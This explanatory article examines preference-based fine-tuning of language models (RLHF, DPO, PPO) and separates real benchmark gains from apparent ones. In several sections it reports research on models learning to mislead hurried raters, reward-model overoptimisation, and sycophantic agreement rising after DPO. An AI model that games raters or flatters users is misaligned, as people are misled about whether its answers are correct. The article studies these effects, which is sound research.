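# Real and apparent gains from preference-based fine-tuning of language models

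## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what counts as a real gain?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so they next train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference-based fine-tuning usually follows. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions.

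The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It is now one of several stages. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert that came out in print in July 2026, divides training after the next-token stage into SFT, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer, supplies the reward. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained mainly on problems with checkable answers and used preference-trained reward models only in its last stage. Lambert credits the preference stage mostly with changes of style, plus "a smaller bump in capabilities". The remaining questions are whether the model gets better at anything that raters don't score, and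 whether raters are right to score it higher.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how many days it is from 3 March to 17 April, and the SFT model writes two answers. Answer A says only "45 days". Answer B is a tidy month-by-month count, but it gives March only 30 days and gets 44. A rater reads both and picks A.

The choice carries very little information. It does not record by how much A is better, or whether either answer is right. To get a training signal out of many such choices, most pipelines assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score, and the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

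$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to that prompt, $A \succ B$ means the rater prefers A to B, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that the rater prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores 1 point higher.

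A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by swapping the output layer for one that produces a single number, and then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the collection of judged pairs, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collection. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, and the rater chose A. The model then gives that choice a 73% probability, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have moved B's score up and A's down. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability or the loss, so no particular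 score means an answer is correct, and two wrong answers can still form a usable pair.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers to rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. The learned score is therefore an imperfect prediction of judgments on which labellers themselves sometimes disagree.

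The language model in training, called the policy, now has something to aim at. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that copy: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In the classic pipeline the optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a fresh answer to the date question, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes that answer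 more or less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as the SFT model did loses 0.23 from its score. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is training against a reward model past the point where true quality stops rising.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a shorter route, which they set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The objective above has an exact solution:

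$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the SFT model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. This also makes the role of $\beta$ easy to see. If the SFT model finds A and B equally likely and A's reward is 1 higher, the best policy favours A by 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The difficulty is $Z(x)$, the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives

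$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting this expression in place of the reward in the reward model's loss leaves a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

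This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model and no sampling during training. At the start the policy equals the SFT model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on the pair falls to 0.63. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

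PPO and DPO start from the same preference pairs and share an objective. But as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO trains on answers that the current policy writes during training, while DPO trains on a fixed set of answers written beforehand.

### Who or what makes the judgement

Nothing in these formulas depends on who chose A. The label enters only as the order of $y_w$ and $y_l$, and it can come from any of these:

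- Hired crowd workers. Ouyang and colleagues recruited theirs through Upwork and Scale AI, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The labeller therefore had to guess what somebody else had wanted.
- Experts with no clock running. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, regard such people as the best available authority and as too expensive for training at scale.
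- Users. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote. Some datasets infer preferences from upvotes on Reddit comments, whose authors never meant them as training data.
- Another language model, with a rubric or without one. People then often speak of RLAIF, with "AI" in place of "human".
- An answer key or a test suite, which can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem.
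- A bare rule, such as "prefer the stronger model's answer".

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that preference-based fine-tuning can run without a judge. Its experiment modified the training of Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose makers had used GPT-4o to score answers from several strong models, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model, the prompts and DPO, but took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a still smaller one, without any person or model comparing them. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. Because the experiment changed the answers as well as the labels, it does not isolate the effect of the judge.

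They showed the same thing more starkly in a toy experiment, where they defined "better" as "contains more bold section headings" and used DPO to train a small Llama model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. The model averaged 5.9 headings before training and 81 afterwards, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it averaged 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed at about 6. DPO amplified whatever difference the pairs contained, which here had nothing to do with quality.

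The method of learning from pairs and the source of the judgements are separate choices, though the name RLHF combines them. Ivison and colleagues remark that this stage of training always involves learning from preferences, but sometimes lacks human feedback or reinforcement learning. If a model improves at maths after DPO on pairs from an answer key, the improvement is evidence for the method, but not for or against people's ability to judge maths. If hurried raters reward a bad habit, the fault may lie with the raters, and a better source of labels could remove the habit without any change to the algorithm.

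### True quality, human rating and the learned stand-in

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that are often conflated. True quality, $R^*$, is what the developer wants, such as a working program or a correct answer. Human rating, $R^{\mathrm{human}}$, is the score people give in the time they have. The learned proxy, $R^{\mathrm{train}}$, is what the policy trains against, usually a reward model that imitates human ratings. Nobody observes true quality directly, so in practice researchers use a gold label, which is the best verdict available from a complete test suite, a known solution, or experts with ample time and all the evidence.

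In the date example, A is the better answer because the correct interval is 45 days. A rater with twenty prompts to get through might well prefer B because it shows its working. A reward model fitted to many such choices might then score worked steps highly even when they are wrong. Better reward modelling helps only with this last problem, because a model that imitated hurried raters perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes.

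Wen and colleagues compared true quality, human ratings and a stand-in for those ratings in a programming task. True quality meant passing every test in a suite that averaged 34 tests per problem. The raters were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. There were too few ratings to train a reward model as the stand-in, so the researchers wrote a reward by hand. It gave full reward for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between human raters. The full test suite correlated with human ratings at only 0.49, so the hand-written reward was a better predictor of raters' approval than whether the program worked.

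### Two ways to gain ten points

How far approval can drift from correctness is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct by the gold label, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters accept, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, which is the rater false positive rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

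Epidemiologists have long used this identity to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models, and warn that reported improvements may reflect the grader's errors instead of progress. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that it also holds for win rates, where $c$ is the share of comparisons in which the new model's answer deserves to win.

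Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval is 60%. After training it is 70%. These invented figures show three ways that could have happened:

| | $c$ | $t$ | $f$ | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60% |
| More answers are correct | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Wrong answers are more convincing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 70% |
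| Correct answers are easier to recognise | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 70% |

A real gain is an improvement by the gold label, which here means a rise in $c$. An apparent gain is a rise in approval without a matching improvement by the gold label, and the clearest case is a rise in $f$. The gain in the last row is harder to classify. It is only apparent by the standard of correctness, since no additional answer is correct, but a user who can now recognise a good answer is better off. If the developer also wants clarity, the gold label has to measure it too. Most training runs will presumably change all three numbers at once.

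We can rewrite the identity as $\text{approval} = f + (t-f)\,c$. The difference $t - f$, which statisticians call Youden's J, is a convenient measure of evaluability, or how reliably a given rater can tell a good answer from a bad one with the time and evidence available. J is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a rater who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, in which case approval carries no information about correctness. In the example J is 0.4, so the model had to become correct on 25 more answers in every hundred to gain ten points of approval. A rise of 20 points in $f$ raised approval by the same amount.

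The balance gets worse as tasks get harder. Suppose the model is right only 20% of the time, and raters accept 70% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. A one-point rise in the model's accuracy adds 0.1 points of approval, while a one-point rise in the share of wrong answers they accept adds 0.8. Training for approval therefore has eight times as much to gain from making wrong answers more acceptable. The arithmetic establishes this incentive, but whether real models respond to it is an empirical question.

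Evaluability depends on both the rater and the answers being rated. Fiedler used the model Mistral Large to judge answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. On answers by Gemma 3 12B, its J was about 0.40 for maths and 0.09 for biology, and the biology figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.38. Error rates measured on one model's answers therefore cannot safely be used to correct approval rates for another model, or for the same model after training. In the invented example, an analyst who measured $f = 0.40$ before training and reused it afterwards would conclude from 70% approval that 75% of answers were correct, when the true figure might still be 50%.

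The false positive rate $f$ can also rise without the model learning to deceive anyone. If half of the wrong answers are blatant errors that raters accept 10% of the time, and half are subtle errors that they accept 70% of the time, then $f = 0.40$. If training fixes every blatant error and leaves the subtle ones alone, $f$ rises to 0.70, although no wrong answer has become more persuasive and the gain is real. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing $f$ only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

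### Where taste is the standard

Some qualities, such as the humour of a joke or the tone of a summary, have no answer key. An improvement in them is still as real as a corrected arithmetic error if an informed, unhurried judge also prefers the new version. For a summary, that judge is someone who has read the original and knows who the summary is for. A rater who has seen only the summary may like its warm tone and not notice that it leaves out the job cuts announced in the original. For a joke, the judge might be someone who has read fifty others by the same model and recognises the pun, because single comparisons can't reveal that sort of repetition.

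The definition depends on who is judging, and careful judges disagree. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. They describe their own model as fitted to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly labellers and researchers. Anyone claiming a gain on a matter of taste should therefore say which audience it is for, and shouldn't claim one where informed judges are evenly split.

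### New ability or steadier use of an old one

A model can make a real gain without learning to do anything new. If it used to solve a certain problem in three attempts out of ten and now solves it in eight, its score rises by any gold label, but it could already solve the problem. Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the general idea that training after the next-token stage draws out what the model already contains. He cites OLMoE, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed almost nothing but this later training. According to a stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capability from the next-token stage, and later training only selects a format for using them. Lambert rejects that as a general account, because base models trained by reinforcement learning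 on maths problems score higher across a range of reasoning tests. However, his counterexample comes from RLVR, so it does not settle what training on preference pairs can do.

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, to study the difference between new ability and steadier use of existing ability. Both are equally useful to someone who asks a question once, but the difference matters more for predicting how far further training can go. The exact solution to the policy objective suggests that the difference is one of degree. The solution only multiplies the SFT model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero. But language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, and the multiplier can be huge. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the SFT model would produce once in a million attempts,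 and that scores one point above all the alternatives, would come up about once in 45 attempts under this solution.

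## Which abilities improve on tests that no rater scores?

The first clear successes of RLHF were measured by human raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used labellers' comparisons to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate examples, 43% of the time. Because labellers both provided the training comparisons and judged the results, we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the gain was real or only apparent.

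OpenAI also tested InstructGPT on ordinary benchmarks, with mixed results. After training on contractors' rankings, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It did worse than GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension tests and on French-to-English translation, though OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing some next-token training into the reinforcement learning. Researchers came to call such losses an alignment tax. InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so its differences from GPT-3 may not all come from training on the rankings.

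In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of many sizes on crowd workers' choices and found that the effect on standard test scores depended on model size. The small models got much worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on prompts without worked examples, and about as well on prompts with them. RLHF with human labellers also barely changed the exam performance of GPT-4, another large model, which scored 73.7% on multiple-choice questions before it and 74.0% after, according to OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023).

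### Two kinds of automatic score

Newer studies use many more tests, some of which are scored mechanically. IFEval sets requirements such as a minimum word count, and a program checks whether the answer meets them. GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), MATH (harder competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) have answer keys. HumanEval runs the model's code against unit tests.

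AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as the judge instead of gold labels. The judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Tone and layout can sway the judge much as they would a person. The common "length-controlled" version adjusts for answer length but not for other aspects of style. A gain on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore more like higher approval from raters than higher accuracy against gold labels.

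TruthfulQA can be scored with or without a rater. Ivison and colleagues used two specially trained GPT classifiers to decide whether written answers were truthful and informative. They also used models to score their safety tests. A classifier detected toxic text in ToxiGen, and GPT-4 detected refusals in XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar. These models make narrower judgments than AlpacaEval's judge, so style has less influence on their scores, though it may still affect them somewhat.

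### Fourteen preference datasets on one model

In the broadest comparison of labels, Ivison and colleagues took one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B (based on Llama 2), and trained it with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Two of these contained the same data but used different rules for choosing the winner. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks, which they grouped into six abilities. The table shows the results for human labels and, for comparison, two datasets that GPT-4 labelled.

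| Dataset | Who or what labelled the pairs | Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Code | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Site visitors | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Site visitors | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Hired annotators | 55.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 |
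| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators, aspect by aspect | 55.2 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 55.7 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 55.3 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, aspect by aspect | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |

Ivison and colleagues also class PRM800k as human data, but they made its pairs by matching an answer that reached the correct result with one that didn't. Training on it raised the reasoning score to 49.7 and the code score to 46.6, and slightly lowered truthfulness and instruction following.

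The UltraFeedback dataset gave the best overall result. GPT-4 rated each of its answers on several qualities, and the answer in each pair with the higher average rating became the preferred one. Training on these pairs raised truthfulness scores by 12.7 points and instruction-following scores by 8.6. No dataset changed factual knowledge scores by more than a point.

Human labels gave less uniform results. Crowd workers' choices in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's work, raised truthfulness by 9 points and safety by 1.3 but lowered reasoning and code. Chatbot Arena visitors' votes raised instruction following by more than 6 points but lowered safety by 24.5 points with the 2023 votes and 33.7 with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers preferred more toxic answers. Their safety category also includes XSTest, though, so part of the fall may come from voters who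 disliked refusals. PPO on the 2023 votes left safety at 79.4 instead of 67.3, still a large drop.

The datasets in this table differ in prompts, answers and size as well as in who labelled them, so the table is not enough to conclude that GPT-4 judges better than people. Size alone matters a good deal. When Ivison and colleagues cut the StackExchange data from 500,000 pairs to about 61,000, the gain in truthfulness disappeared. AlpacaFarm comes closest to a fair comparison because its human and GPT-4 labels come from one project. The overall averages were 56.2 with human labels and 56.9 with GPT-4 labels, and the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. The SFT model had scored 56.8, so neither set of labels changed the average much.

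Within UltraFeedback, the choice of preferred answer mattered more than the quality of the answers. Training on 10,000 prompts gave an average score of 57.3 with answers from only the strongest models and 57.5 with answers from only the weakest.

Ivison and colleagues then switched to PPO to find out how much a better reward model would help. They compared two reward models trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, one with 13 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion. They first tested each as a selector, having the SFT model write 16 answers to every question and the reward model pick one. The larger reward model picked better answers. On GSM8K, the SFT model alone scored 46%, compared with 60.5% using the smaller selector and 67% using the larger one. On a coding test, the corresponding figures were 19.3%, 29.3% and 37.2%.

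Little of that advantage carried over to the policy. The policy scored 53% on GSM8K after PPO with the smaller reward model and 58% with the larger one. The average across all abilities rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the gain coming from GSM8K and none from code. The GSM8K score reached 62% when PPO used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set. Adding maths and code prompts to the general mixture did not consistently improve scores in either subject.

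### The stages of a current open recipe

Most developers publish scores only for their finished models, so readers can't tell what the preference stage contributed. The Allen Institute for AI, where Ivison and colleagues also worked, is an exception. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives scores after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR for three model sizes, and the institute trained its OLMo 2 models with nearly the same recipe. In both projects, GPT-4o labelled most of the pairs. It rated answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred answer in the pair, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one.

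Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

| Test | How it is scored | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 405B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | **Model judge** | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 16.9 → 44.1 → 42.8 |
| IFEval | Program | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 72.4 → 83.8 → 85.6 |
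| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | – | 61.3 → 73.5 → 73.2 |
| Safety, several tests | Mostly classifier models | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 | 93.8 → 91.9 → 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Answer key | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 | 78.4 → 85.7 → 87.6 |
| MATH | Answer key | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 35.9 → 46.8 → 49.7 |
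| HumanEval, ten attempts | Test suite | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 | – |
| MMLU | Answer key | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | 76.1 → 78.0 → 77.3 |
| PopQA | Answer key | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 35.4 → 36.4 → 37.5 |

The largest gain in every column is on AlpacaEval 2, which is scored by a model judge, so the headline averages are misleading. Tülu 3 8B gained an average of 4.1 points from DPO across all 12 tests, but 2.6 points without AlpacaEval 2. Excluding that test lowers the average gain from 3.6 to 1.8 points for the 70B model and from about 2.2 to 0.3 for the 405B model. At the largest size, nearly all of the average gain from the preference stage therefore came from the test scored by another model. OLMo 2 32B held up better, with a gain of 4.8 points on the other nine tests.

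Selection also affects these scores, because Lambert and colleagues chose the mix of preference pairs for the 8B and 70B models partly for its highest average on these development tests. They kept a second set of tests aside to check for overfitting, but the table shows results from the first set. Not every attempt helped. In trials with UltraFeedback on an early SFT checkpoint, only a version of DPO that corrects for answer length beat the checkpoint's average of 55.7. It averaged 57.3 with its best settings and 46.8 with its worst.

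### Instruction following

Two of the three tests in Ivison and colleagues' instruction-following category are versions of AlpacaEval. Their PPO model with the 13B reward model had a win rate of 26.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 5.0% for the SFT model. That difference alone adds 7 points to the category average, which rose by 10.2 points. At least two thirds of the gain in "instruction following" therefore came from tests judged by GPT-4, and the model had been trained on GPT-4's preferences.

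When they continued PPO for three passes over the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but IFEval peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K at the end of it. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. The lowest penalty they plotted gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score but a clear loss on GSM8K.

IFEval still gives good evidence of a real gain. DPO added 8.3 points for Tülu 3 8B and between 6 and 17 points for the four OLMo 2 models. The two larger Tülu 3 models gained only 0.5 and 2.6 points, perhaps because they already scored about 82 after SFT. Another possible reason is that Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model, but not the 70B, on nearly 20,000 pairs that needed no judge. To make these pairs, GPT-4o loosened one requirement in a prompt, and an answer to the loosened version became the rejected answer to the original.

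The requirements in those pairs came from the 25 types that IFEval defines. The model does follow them more often, which helps a user who asks for exactly three paragraphs. It is less clear how far this carries over to other kinds of instructions, such as a request to keep an apology brief without sounding curt.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested DPO with several sets of preference pairs on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through instruction training, and the same ability improved most. With the OLMo 2 preference mix, labelled by GPT-4o, IFEval rose by 9.2 points and the average over seven tests rose by 3.2. Five other sets were labelled only by the rule that a larger model's answer beats a smaller model's. They raised IFEval by 2.3 points on average and the seven-test average by about half a point. Their IFEval results ranged from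 a gain of 5.8 points to a small loss.

Even gains on tests with model judges can reverse. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. DPO raised the Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.8% to 19.2%, and the Qwen model's from 8.5% to 17.2%. They also scored published Llama3-8B checkpoints from an earlier study on Arena-Hard, another test with a model judge, using GPT-4.1 because the original judge was no longer available. The SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%. On a newer set of hard prompts, they scored 9.2% and 2.3%. All eight preference-trained checkpoints scored below the SFT model on both sets. Qu and colleagues caution against comparing these scores with ones from the older judge, but the same judge scored every checkpoint within each set, so the reversal is hard to dismiss.

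### Truthfulness

Gains on TruthfulQA remain when no rater scores the answers. Lambert and colleagues used a multiple-choice form of the test, which compares the probabilities the model gives to true and false options, so writing style can't affect the score. DPO on GPT-4o's labels added 9.3 points for Tülu 3 8B and 12.2 for the 70B model. The OLMo 2 models gained between 4 and 12 points. RLVR changed little afterwards in most cases, so most of the gain after SFT came from the preference stage. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, DPO added 7.6 points for the Llama model and 3.5 for the Qwen model.

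The original UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA questions, so training on it could inflate truthfulness scores. Ivison and colleagues removed those questions before their main runs. They also trained a model on only the 811 pairs that contained them, and its truthfulness score fell slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7.

However, a model can score higher on TruthfulQA by declining to repeat popular myths, without knowing any more than before, and the flat scores for factual knowledge suggest that this is what happened. Nor does training on preference pairs automatically raise the score, since the five rule-labelled sets in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* left it unchanged on average.

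Preference tuning can also make models less truthful in conversation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B, the successor to OLMo 2, agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed up through RLVR. Of the roughly 260,000 DPO pairs, a simple rule labelled 125,000 by always preferring the answer from Qwen3-32B to one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and a GPT judge labelled another 125,000. Training on only the judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the rule-labelled ones. Humans labelled neither set, so catering to human raters cannot fully explain sycophancy.

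### Safety

DPO lowered the safety average in all seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Six of the seven already averaged above 93 after SFT, so they had little room to improve. GPT-4o's four rating scales also didn't include a separate one for harm, so the labels may not have favored well-judged refusals. The lack of a harm scale can't fully explain the drop, because UltraFeedback's similar ratings left safety unchanged in Ivison and colleagues' runs, although those used a different pair of tests.

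Together with the Chatbot Arena results, these figures suggest that a model's safety depends closely on the preference labels used to train it. Training on labels from crowd workers who were choosing with harmlessness in mind, as in HH-RLHF, raised safety a little, while training on votes from Chatbot Arena visitors, who judged answers to their own prompts, lowered it a great deal.

### Maths and code

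Mathematics improved even though GPT-4o rated most of the Tülu 3 pairs without an answer key. DPO added 10.5 points on MATH for the 8B model and 8.6 for the 70B model. On GSM8K, it added 6 to 8 points for every OLMo 2 model. Qu and colleagues found gains of 5.8 and 2.3 points on GSM8K with UltraFeedback. These gains are real because the tests are scored against an answer key, regardless of how persuasive the working looks.

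Gains in maths and reasoning are less dependable than gains in truthfulness. For the 405B model, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. When Ivison and colleagues repeated their experiment on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the reasoning score from 58.6 to 56.2 and raised truthfulness by 12 points. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the rule-labelled sets changed GSM8K scores by an average of -0.03 points and scores on a set of 500 MATH problems by +0.48. The GPT-4o-labelled mix added 3.6 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH.

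The result also depends on the preference method. Qu and colleagues trained the same Llama model, which scored 49.2% on GSM8K after SFT, with DPO and ten other methods, and the resulting scores ranged from 39.6% to 55.0%. Ivison and colleagues' PPO models worked through maths problems step by step far more often than their DPO models, even without examples to imitate. Part of the gain in successful runs may therefore come from more consistent use of a skill the model already had. Preference pairs can still improve a model when imitation does not. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on the preferred answers lowered every score of its reasoning model, while DPO with those answers and weaker rejected ones raised performance.

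The tables show almost no benefit for coding. The best dataset in Ivison and colleagues' comparison raised the coding score by 1.5 points, while two datasets of human votes, StackExchange and Chatbot Arena 2024, lowered it by 5.5 and 7.4 points. The HumanEval score fell by 2.3 points for Tülu 3 8B and changed by 1.5 points or less for the larger Tülu 3 models.

But these tests count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes, and most users want the first attempt to work. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts already has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, so improving to 80% would barely change its score. The score would fall if the model's answers became less varied, since it could then repeat one wrong approach ten times. The published stage tables therefore don't show whether preference training makes first attempts at code more reliable. The selection experiment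 with 16 answers shows there was room for improvement, since choosing well nearly doubled the share of first choices that worked.

### Factual knowledge

If preference training taught facts, scores on PopQA should rise, because its questions have short answers that the model must recall. The stage tables show no consistent change. The score was level for Tülu 3 8B, fell by 2.3 points for the 70B model, and changed by a point or less for the 405B model and all four OLMo 2 models. MMLU scores rose by 2 to 4 points for Tülu 3, but Lambert and colleagues let the model reason before choosing an option, so part of the gain may come from better reasoning about facts it had already learned. MMLU scores did not rise for the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and they rose by about half a point in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

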